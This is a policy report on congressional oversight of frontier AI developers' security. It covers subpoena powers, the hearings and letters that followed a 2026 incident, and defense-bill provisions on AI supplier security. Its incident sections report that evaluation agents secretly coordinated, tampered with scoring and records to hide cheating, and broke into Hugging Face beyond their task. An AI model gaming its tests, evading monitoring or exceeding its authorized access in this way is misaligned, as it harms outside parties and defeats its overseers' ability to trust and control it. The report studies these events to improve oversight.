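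GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or an agreement with the company already entitles it to see them. Federal contracts often give it access to records directly related to the contract. For a contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon, those might include invoices and performance records, but probably not the network where Anthropic trains its next model. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can also subpoena contractors, but the contracting law, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, ties this power to matters such as the contract's pricing and performance.

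Congress can extend GAO's authority to examine private companies, and it has done so before. One statute lets GAO request the books and records of private energy businesses, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 771*. In March 2020 Congress went further for companies that received pandemic aid, letting GAO examine their records, interview people and inspect facilities, according to a note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2023 Edition* (2023). A similar clause for frontier developers would be short, but GAO would also need specialists who could use the access.

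### How questions can lead to better security

Oversight can give a company a stronger reason not to neglect its security. For example, the documents Backpage finally handed over showed that it had edited ads to remove words suggesting that the people advertised were children. When the subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, Backpage closed its adult section within hours, although many of the ads moved to other parts of the site.

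Exposure like this works only if a damaging fact exists in writing, investigators find it, and the public cares. Publishing an unfixed weakness in how a company protects its model weights would also help thieves. A committee could tell the company about the weakness privately and set a date for publishing it, as researchers who find software flaws often do. The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the weakness quickly, and the public still learns what happened.

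Companies may also improve their security to head off a law or influence what it requires, but only if they believe one could pass. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants inquiries to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind, which would make a law seem more likely. So would the investigations and new rules that House Democrats have promised from January, as Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. But the president could veto a bill, and hearings can take many years to lead to a law. Seven tobacco executives told a House subcommittee under oath in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products until 2009.

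A credible threat of legislation can affect a company's budget well before a bill passes. Detailed rules may come too late. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, objected that if a rule takes two or three years to develop, the technology may have changed by then.

A committee can also put a company's reputation at stake by letting outsiders compare it with its rivals. If the committee asks six developers the same ten questions and publishes the answers, the developer with the weakest limits on access to its model weights has a reason to tighten them. A hearing with a single chief executive doesn't allow that comparison, and the company can present itself as a political target.

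Congress can also push an agency to use powers it already has. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the House Oversight Committee on 2 December that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission should act more aggressively under existing law. To bring a case over a developer's security claims, the commission would need staff, evidence of a specific false claim, and willing leaders. Its chair sits on the SI Force, which is also trying to keep the same developers cooperating voluntarily.

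Most research on whether oversight changes conduct is about federal agencies. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar, found in 2018 that problems at agencies were less likely to recur if a committee had held a hearing on them. Committees may pick problems that are easier to fix, which would exaggerate the effect. GAO has long reported that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years, but GAO chooses what to recommend and judges whether agencies have done it. Neither result transfers easily to AI developers, because they do not need Congress to renew their budgets. The Backpage case shows that an investigation can change a company's behavior, but it is one case, and the company was also facing lawsuits and criminal charges.

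### Following one question through four tools

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress relies on outsiders to report trouble, from "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for trouble itself. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim who could report it. But if a spy copies a model's weights, even the owner may not notice, so Congress has to use police patrol oversight to learn whether the leading developers could stop a foreign state from stealing their weights.

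A committee chair might start by writing to six AI developers to ask how many people can copy their model weights, which RAND security level they have reached, and when an outside team last tested whether it could steal a model. Within a month, four companies might reply with numbers, and two might say only that they use "industry-leading safeguards." The committee would then know which companies to press for details, but it would not have verified any of the answers.

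Next, the committee subpoenas all six companies' penetration test reports from the past two years, along with lists of faults they have not fixed. According to one report, hired testers copied a dummy model in four days without setting off an alarm. That proves the company is vulnerable, because a state could do at least as well. The other five reports are clean, but that doesn't prove those companies are secure, because state hackers are better than commercial testers.

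The committee also asks the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit what the government knows. About a year later, GAO reports how often agencies warned developers about foreign attackers, whether any agency had tested a developer's defenses, and who was responsible for that testing. If no agency had done it, Congress can fix that gap without new rules for companies. The committee should request the audit the same week it sends the first letter, because the audit takes the longest.

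Finally, Congress could pass a law requiring a report from the NSA. The agency's hackers would attack the defenses of any developer that agreed, send the full results to the intelligence committees, and publish a summary without technical details. This option comes closest to answering the original question, but it needs a law and the companies' consent, and the results would start to go out of date as soon as a company changed its network. Congress would also learn something from a developer's refusal, though the developer might reasonably fear revealing its weaknesses to the NSA.

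### What gets in the way

The best evidence about foreign attacks is classified. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch claims the final say on whether a member needs to know a particular secret. Agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, but they have no such duty to the commerce committees, which would probably handle a bill on developers' security. A senator who learns in a closed session that a foreign service has copied a model may be unable to tell colleagues why the bill is urgent.

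Trade secrets are a weaker legal obstacle. Courts have held that a law against public disclosure does not by itself let agencies or companies withhold documents from Congress. Committees, especially in the House, also do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, though they usually give it weight. A developer can argue more persuasively that its documents might be easier to steal from a committee than from the company. Investigators can address that concern by reading the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and accepting some redactions.

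Subpoenas can also discourage candor. A company that expects a committee to read its penetration test reports may order fewer tests or tell the testers to write less down. Committees could reduce this effect by being more lenient with companies that found and fixed serious faults than with companies that never looked for them.

Congress is short of technical expertise. It closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and many committees would struggle to judge whether a containment design was sound. They can hire consultants or borrow specialists from agencies. A specialist borrowed from the NSA would understand state attackers well but might hesitate to criticize the NSA.

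Divided committee jurisdiction adds to the problem. Several committees may write to the same developer and ask about access to model weights in different ways, which will make the replies hard to compare. Chairs could agree on one set of questions, but each would have to share the credit.

Members waste some of the remaining time on partisan display. In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. According to Newsday, one member raised the possibility of models refusing to help American forces take lethal action, and another brought up the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. A discussion that covers all of these serious subjects is unlikely to establish who can copy a model's weights.

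The majority party also controls the schedule and the subpoenas. In August, House Democrats had to send Speaker Mike Johnson a letter asking him to arrange hearings with AI chief executives (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Under a law known as the rule of seven, seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate's homeland security committee, can request information from an agency without the majority's support. The law does not apply to companies, and courts have not settled whether members can enforce it.

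## How Congress responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and other developers soon admitted to similar incidents. Members of Congress from both parties responded with letters, a request for a briefing and several hearings. They got some written answers, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify. It is hard to find a security measure that a developer adopted because Congress asked for it.

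### The July break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. To prove that it had broken in, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one started leaving messages in a software service that the agents shared.

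By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal answers. But they expected the scoring system to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they spent much of their effort tampering with the targets, the records or the scoring. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

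The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and began on 11 July. About 700 agents joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Greenblatt and the other two investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to beat, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

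Early accounts gave a different motive. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's admission, described an attempt to steal the test's answers. Storing answers more securely could reduce the risk of such theft, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Removing impossible tasks would help more, though the main protection is to keep agents from reaching outside systems, whatever they are looking for.

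*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's own timeline. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not understand the implications. It rebuilt the affected service and resumed cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents quickly set up the board again. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message on the earlier board. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day.

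People may have warned OpenAI too. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites media reports that the company had heard its training approach could lead to such an incident. The New York Times later reported that executives had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity. Both claims rest on press reports, and the company's internal emails would be much better evidence.

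### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed soon afterward that its models had hacked three companies without its knowledge, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). By December, CyberScoop's Johnson had also listed Google and Meta among the developers whose models had carried out hacks.

Estimates of the number of incidents vary widely because people are counting different things. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, but these include agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions. In October, two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents", a figure that covers escapes, evasion of monitoring and "other unexpected actions". Neither figure is a count of break-ins, and nobody outside the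 companies can produce one because no federal law specifically requires developers to report them.

### Letters in July and August

Two days after OpenAI's admission, House members proposed a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 31 July the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, wrote to OpenAI. They asked how its models had got past the safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. They also requested a briefing. Briefings are private, so the public and most other members learn little from them.

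On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led letters to OpenAI and Anthropic asking both companies to publish the logs of their incidents. The letters contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due on 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

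Both companies replied, though OpenAI was a week late. In a response published on 2 September, Rep. Greg Casar called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because it did not include the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). He added that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not public release. OpenAI had a decent reason to refuse, since the logs probably contain working attack techniques. Its case would have been weaker if a committee had offered to read them in private, but Casar was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena.

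He also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" framework for AI, so he was unlikely to support the request.

### Questions from senators in September

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more authority than Casar because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. In a letter made public on 10 September, he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, including internal communications about its decisions. He called it "reckless" to have continued testing after staff detected the problem. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of giving the outside investigators too little information about what led to the attack and what followed.

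Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI on 9 September. He wanted a reply by 24 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. His letter, which appears in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026), cites reports that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate, that OpenAI had restricted the independent audit, and that its newest model was harder to audit. The complaint about the audit was partly fair, because OpenAI did limit what METR could study, but the investigators found the company forthcoming within those limits.

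Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to information that would let them assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had investigated extensively, published a detailed report and was strengthening its security. The statement did not address Van Hollen's request or Hawley's demand for internal records.

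Other members appealed to their own leaders and the White House. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to advance AI legislation, noting that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). On 24 September, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who had also become national security adviser in 2025. Young wanted the National Security Council to hold formal talks with AI developers and cyber experts (Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026)). He warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

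The White House did start working more formally with the developers. Trump and six companies signed the September accord five days after Young's letter, and the SI Force followed on 4 October. But the accord grew out of a dinner conversation that week, so Young was probably asking for something close to what the administration was already inclined to do.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee, part of the Senate's homeland security committee, held a hearing called "Rogue AI" the day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers, so the senators may not have had them when they questioned the witnesses. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman had declined an invitation to appear. A subpoena could have compelled him to, but Hawley would generally have needed a committee vote or the consent of Andy Kim, the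 subcommittee's senior Democrat.

METR's president, Chris Painter, was the closest the senators had to a witness. He put the number of agents at about 10,000, lower than in METR's own report. He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what frontier models can do. Kim also worried that many incidents may never become public.

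Painter could explain what METR had studied, but not who at OpenAI had seen the May warning, how they had interpreted it or who had approved the return to testing, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the company's own investigation. That information could come only from OpenAI's staff and records.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety group Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout development and said that people must remain able to inspect models' reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon models might communicate in ways that people can't follow, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and other text that they could not fully understand. METR relied largely on the agents' reasoning to work out why they attacked Hugging Face. If investigators can't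 read a later model's reasoning, they may be able to establish what it did but not why.

The senators disagreed about China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that slowing American development would help China, while Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate without controls. The dispute had limited bearing on containment, since developers can block a test agent's route to the internet without pausing AI development. But containment also involves monitoring, which takes a lot of computing, so a rule that applied to every American developer would still slow them somewhat.

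Hawley used much of his time to argue that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, asked for updated laws on information sharing and a clear federal contact for companies under attack. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Ordinary security measures can still defeat some AI-assisted attacks, but Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

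### The October letter and the new caucus

On 13 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the head of the SI Force and the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted a national response based on standards, testing, auditing and the use of AI for defense. Under their proposal, CAISSI would write standards faster, and both it and the Energy Department's laboratories would have enough capacity to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to their work.

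The letter went to the right people for most of its requests, but not for funding. The senators told the administration to make sure CAISSI had enough money, although Congress sets the center's budget and a larger appropriation would have done more than a letter. The White House set dates for outside audits in December, but the companies had already promised those audits two weeks before the senators wrote.

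Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its leaders, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as reasons for starting it.

A caucus is a voluntary group of members. It cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas, so it cannot force a developer to answer questions. This caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after an incident to brief lawmakers, and to help members who do not sit on the relevant committees. That could reduce the confusion caused by divided jurisdiction. Republican support also matters, because a bill will probably need some Republican votes to pass the Senate or override a veto.

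### The December hearings

On 2 December, nearly four months after Casar asked the Speaker for hearings, two House Oversight subcommittees held one. Its stated topic, according to the title listed in the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), was how to respond to cyber incidents involving AI, but much of the debate was about whether Congress should regulate the companies.

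Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said that developers must secure their own systems if their models can break into others, and that a model's power or unpredictability does not excuse weak security. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to require testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Republicans preferred to start with existing law.

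The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about the remedy. Neil Chilson, who wanted regulators to use existing laws, said the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. This supports Frost's point about responsibility and fits OpenAI's timeline, in which staff saw part of the problem in May and the company resumed testing anyway. Johnson adds that METR and others blame the hacks partly on developers' lowering their models' guardrails during tests. Doing so can be legitimate, but it makes the outer barriers more important.

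Democrats ended the hearing with a promise of investigations from January, but they had no power yet to start them.

The House subcommittee that requested a briefing in July scheduled its own hearing for 10 December, on AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The House Homeland Security Committee listed as witnesses the head of Dragos, a policy officer from the security company Armadin, the director of an industrial cybersecurity coalition and a researcher from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies. They are well placed to discuss whether power plants and water utilities could withstand an attack, but none of them can explain why OpenAI didn't notice an attack that its own agents were carrying out.

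### What a proper investigation would need

The day before the Senate hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published Toh's proposal that investigators look for systemic failures and use the findings to write meaningful regulation. For the July break-in, that would mean investigating well beyond the week that METR studied. Congress would need to know why the May warning had no effect and who weighed the risks of resuming the tests. It would also need to know whether Anthropic, Google and Meta had made similar choices, because a failure shared by several developers is a better reason for a general rule than one company's mistake.

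METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, but they would need OpenAI's consent. In remarks published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, two experts said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They said no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it, and proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR.

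METR's report is good evidence for this proposal. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern influenced judgment calls while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything important. But an investigator with a legal right to the records would not need to worry about future invitations.

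The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is the obvious model for investigating AI incidents. It looks for causes and does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes airlines and manufacturers more willing to cooperate. An AI version would need a statute, money and scarce specialists, so it could take years to set up. A congressional committee could do some of the investigating sooner by subpoenaing the records from May to July and hiring outside experts to read them in private. It would have to say clearly that it was gathering facts for legislation.

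### What changed after July, and why

Several things did change at OpenAI and in the White House. The table sets each change against what Congress had done by then.

| Change | Date in 2026 | Most likely cause | Part played by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets METR and Redwood investigate | From 29 July | The break-in and public pressure | Little visible |
| OpenAI pauses some training, cuts access and adds monitoring | August | The break-in | Members had asked for information, not for these measures |
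| OpenAI publishes its report | 26 August | The break-in and public pressure | Possibly some, as House questions were due two days earlier |
| OpenAI and Anthropic answer House Democrats | By 2 September | The August letters | Direct |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September | A second escape | None visible |
| Six companies sign the September accord | 29 September | Mark Zuckerberg's initiative and White House support | The Speaker's conversation with Zuckerberg |
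| SI Force demands incident reports | 9 October | New disclosures by Anthropic | None visible |
| White House sets audit deadlines | 3 December | The accord had no dates | Unclear |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* attributes OpenAI's decision to bring in METR to pressure from advocacy groups, the House cybersecurity subcommittee and state attorneys general, who had told the company to preserve its records. The subcommittee's letter cannot have caused the decision, because METR's team was at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, two days before Ogles and Ramirez wrote it. The attorneys general are a more plausible influence because they can sue.

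OpenAI's technical changes addressed faults that the break-in exposed, and they included steps that no letter from Congress had requested, such as removing shared services like the one the agents had used. Lawsuits don't explain the August measures well either, because the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued over the break-in on 29 September, well after OpenAI had announced them. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Fear of a lawsuit could still have influenced OpenAI earlier, since one was easy to foresee.

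The influence of the press is easier to trace, and the press exerted much of it through Congress. Reporters and company insiders influenced Congress's questions more than Congress influenced the companies' security. Blumenthal's letter relied on a New York Times investigation published six days before. Hawley's letter cited public warnings from AI researchers, including one who had just resigned from Anthropic.

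Congress may have influenced companies in ways that the order of events doesn't show. A company may tighten its security to make a future law look unnecessary, and its executives are unlikely to say so. The accord is the most likely example, because it followed a conversation with the Speaker and its text allows for its steps to become law. But that conversation was an informal talk at a dinner, which is very different from oversight. Congress probably added to the pressure on developers without causing any specific improvement in containment. Its clearest achievements were getting written answers and putting METR's findings on the public record.

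### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so some of the members who wrote letters in 2026 will be able to schedule hearings and seek subpoenas. Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, is a natural candidate to lead it. Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate committee that oversees CAISI. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that investigated Backpage, and if he becomes its chair, he will have subpoena power and experienced investigators.

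Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but he and Blumenthal have worked together on AI legislation, and the new majority has no reason to drop his inquiry. Keeping it bipartisan would make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss as a political attack.

House subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, and a new House needs several weeks to adopt rules and assign members to committees. A committee might issue its first subpoena to a developer in February 2027. If the company resisted for as long as Backpage did before a judge ordered it to comply, the order would come in December 2027, about 17 months after the break-in. A committee would get the most important records faster if it first asked for only a few, such as the May alert and documents on the decision to resume testing, and offered to read them at OpenAI's offices.

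Democrats will find it easier to question the companies than to make the administration act on what they learn, because controlling Congress does not give a party control of the agencies.

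## Laws that encourage security without requiring it of every developer

Congress can encourage developers to improve their security without imposing a general mandate, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense bill, as Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The provisions already in force therefore deal mainly with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

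| Instrument | How it works | Example | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | A company must meet security rules to win a contract | Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA (in force) | The Pentagon's AI contractors | Developers that don't sell to the Pentagon |
| Required guidance | An agency must write advice that companies may follow | Section 6601 of the same law (in force) | Developers that choose to use it | Developers that ignore it |
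| Required report | An agency must tell Congress what it has done or found | Section 1512 of the same law (in force) | The Pentagon | Developers, except through what the agency knows about them |
| Public test facility | The government supplies equipment and experts | Section 401 of the Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers that bring in their models | Developers that stay away |
| Funding | The government pays for research, staff or repairs | Section 102 of the same draft | CAISSI, which would get more money | Developers' own security budgets |
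| Safe harbor | A company that follows set practices gets legal protection | The 2015 information sharing law (due to expire 11 December) | Companies that fear lawsuits | Companies with little to fear from them |

### Security rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

Section 1513, which became law on 18 December 2025, is the strongest of these provisions and comes closer than any other federal law to requiring developers to protect their model weights from foreign states. It orders the secretary of defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, and to make contractors follow it by amending the department's contracting rules or taking "other similar action". The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists the dangers the framework must cover, including insiders, counterfeit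 parts, poisoned training data, tampering and model theft. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers that handle classified and military information.

The statute directs the Pentagon to build on its existing programs where feasible, and names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), therefore expected contractors to meet the new rules through that program. But the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase in July, so contractors might assess their own compliance with any AI rules, an approach that worked badly the last time.

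Self-assessment carries some legal risk. The law firm Freshfields notes that throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity requirements but not complied with them. The department generally brings such cases under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and gives whistleblowers a share of the money. An engineer who knows that a developer's security report is false therefore has a reason to come forward. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if the contract contains a requirement specific enough to violate.

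The Pentagon may not write the framework or the contract rules soon, because Section 1513 sets no deadline for either and requires the secretary to weigh the harm from slowing AI development against the security benefits. Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 favored speed. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote the strategy's statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and conclude that Congress may have to be persistent in checking the secretary's analysis of harms and benefits. Kraus was more hopeful, because Hegseth had also called for AI "employed securely". The July suspension is only a weak reason for doubt, since officials meant it largely to spare small businesses.

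A purchasing condition also influences a developer only as much as the buyer's business matters to it. A developer would not build SL5 facilities to keep a contract like Anthropic's, worth up to $200 million, though it might well pay for tighter access controls and an outside test. The condition also does not apply to a company the Pentagon refuses to buy from. To the extent that the supply-chain designation keeps Anthropic out of defense work, section 1513 does not cover one of the most capable developers.

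### Which of a developer's systems section 1513 reaches

Suppose a developer sells its current model to both the Pentagon and the public, is training a successor, and offers a small photo-editing model only to consumers. Section 1513 covers an AI system "acquired by" the Pentagon and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including the weights, source code, training data, methods and evaluation software. The definition applies to this company as follows.

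| System | Does section 1513 reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Current model on the Pentagon's networks | Yes | The Pentagon acquired it |
| Master copy of the current model's weights at the company | Yes | Weights are a named component |
| The same weights on servers for public customers | Probably | They are the same weights, but the Pentagon must tailor its rules narrowly and could leave these servers out |
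| Training data and methods behind the current model | Yes | The definition names both |
| The successor, still in training | Not yet | The Pentagon has not acquired it |
| The successor's test environment | Mostly no | Only software used to evaluate an acquired system counts |
| The photo-editing model | No | The Pentagon never bought it |

The successor is the company's most valuable model, and thieves could have months to steal it before the Pentagon buys it. Security for the current model would give the successor some protection, because the two probably share many training methods, which the company must already guard, and may sit on the same storage network. But the company could instead move its defense work to a separate, well-guarded network and leave the rest unchanged. Section 1513 would do even less for containment. It would probably not have covered most of the July break-in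 at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the model behind most of the activity and the Pentagon had presumably not acquired it.

Whether the section covers a developer also depends on who signs the contract. The section applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host a covered system. If a cloud company sells the model to the Pentagon, the cloud company is the contractor, and the developer may fall outside the definition. The Pentagon could close this gap by making its contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as it often does with other security rules.

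### What the Pentagon owes Congress

Three other sections of the 2026 law direct the Pentagon to improve its own AI security. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on securing AI against tampering, jailbreaks, data leaks and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The Pentagon also had to review its practices and report to the armed services committees on any gaps and any new powers or money it needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute puts both in section 1513.

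Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the models the department uses and guidelines for those it may buy. The assessment covers security as well as performance, so it could affect which developers win contracts. However, it is required only for "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

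Section 1535 sets up a steering committee of senior officials to prepare for AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. It is led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose policies for adopting and controlling such systems, assess what adversaries are building and analyze the threats. It has no budget or staff of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. It could recommend stronger protection for developers' weights, but its mandate doesn't require this.

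| Section | What was due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Steering committee in place | 1 April 2026 |
| 1533 | Assessment team in place, with a briefing to Congress within 30 days | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Update to Congress on the supplier framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on the Pentagon's AI security | 31 August 2026 |
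| 1535 | Steering committee's report to Congress | 31 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment method finished | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Major systems assessed | 1 January 2028 |

The first five deadlines have passed, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met any of them. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the steering committee existed. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still owed. The lack of public confirmation is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the law requires the Pentagon to send the documents to committees but doesn't require anyone to publish them. The armed services committees could publish a list of the reports they have received, with dates, which would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets.

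Individual members of Congress can also press for information. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the steering committee within 60 days. Such requests will matter more after January, because the committee continues until the end of 2027 but is not required to tell Congress anything after its report.

The schedule for section 1533 looks too slow. A developer that releases a new model every three months would release six between the law's enactment and the deadline for the assessment method. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon may therefore settle how it buys frontier models eight months before its deadline for deciding how to assess them.

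### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The FY2027 NDAA was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December, and the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. But Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including the stopgap funding bill needed to keep the government open, while the House had kept the two apart. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so this one will probably pass too, though possibly in a different package.

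Section 234 of the final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), creates a pilot program on automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools search an organization's networks for sensitive data and flag copies that too many people can open. They could find a forgotten copy of a model's weights on a Pentagon server, but a Pentagon pilot is unlikely to search a developer's own network.

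An early proposal from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Committee proposals can change a lot before the final text. The reporting program would be useful even if it covered only military systems, because Congress would see how such reporting works before deciding whether to require it of developers.

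The final text of the NDAA also contains the year's Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets policy for the spy agencies. The House Intelligence Committee approved its version in July with AI among its priorities (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). This part of the bill matters because the previous year's NDAA gave the NSA its most relevant duty through the intelligence act it contained.

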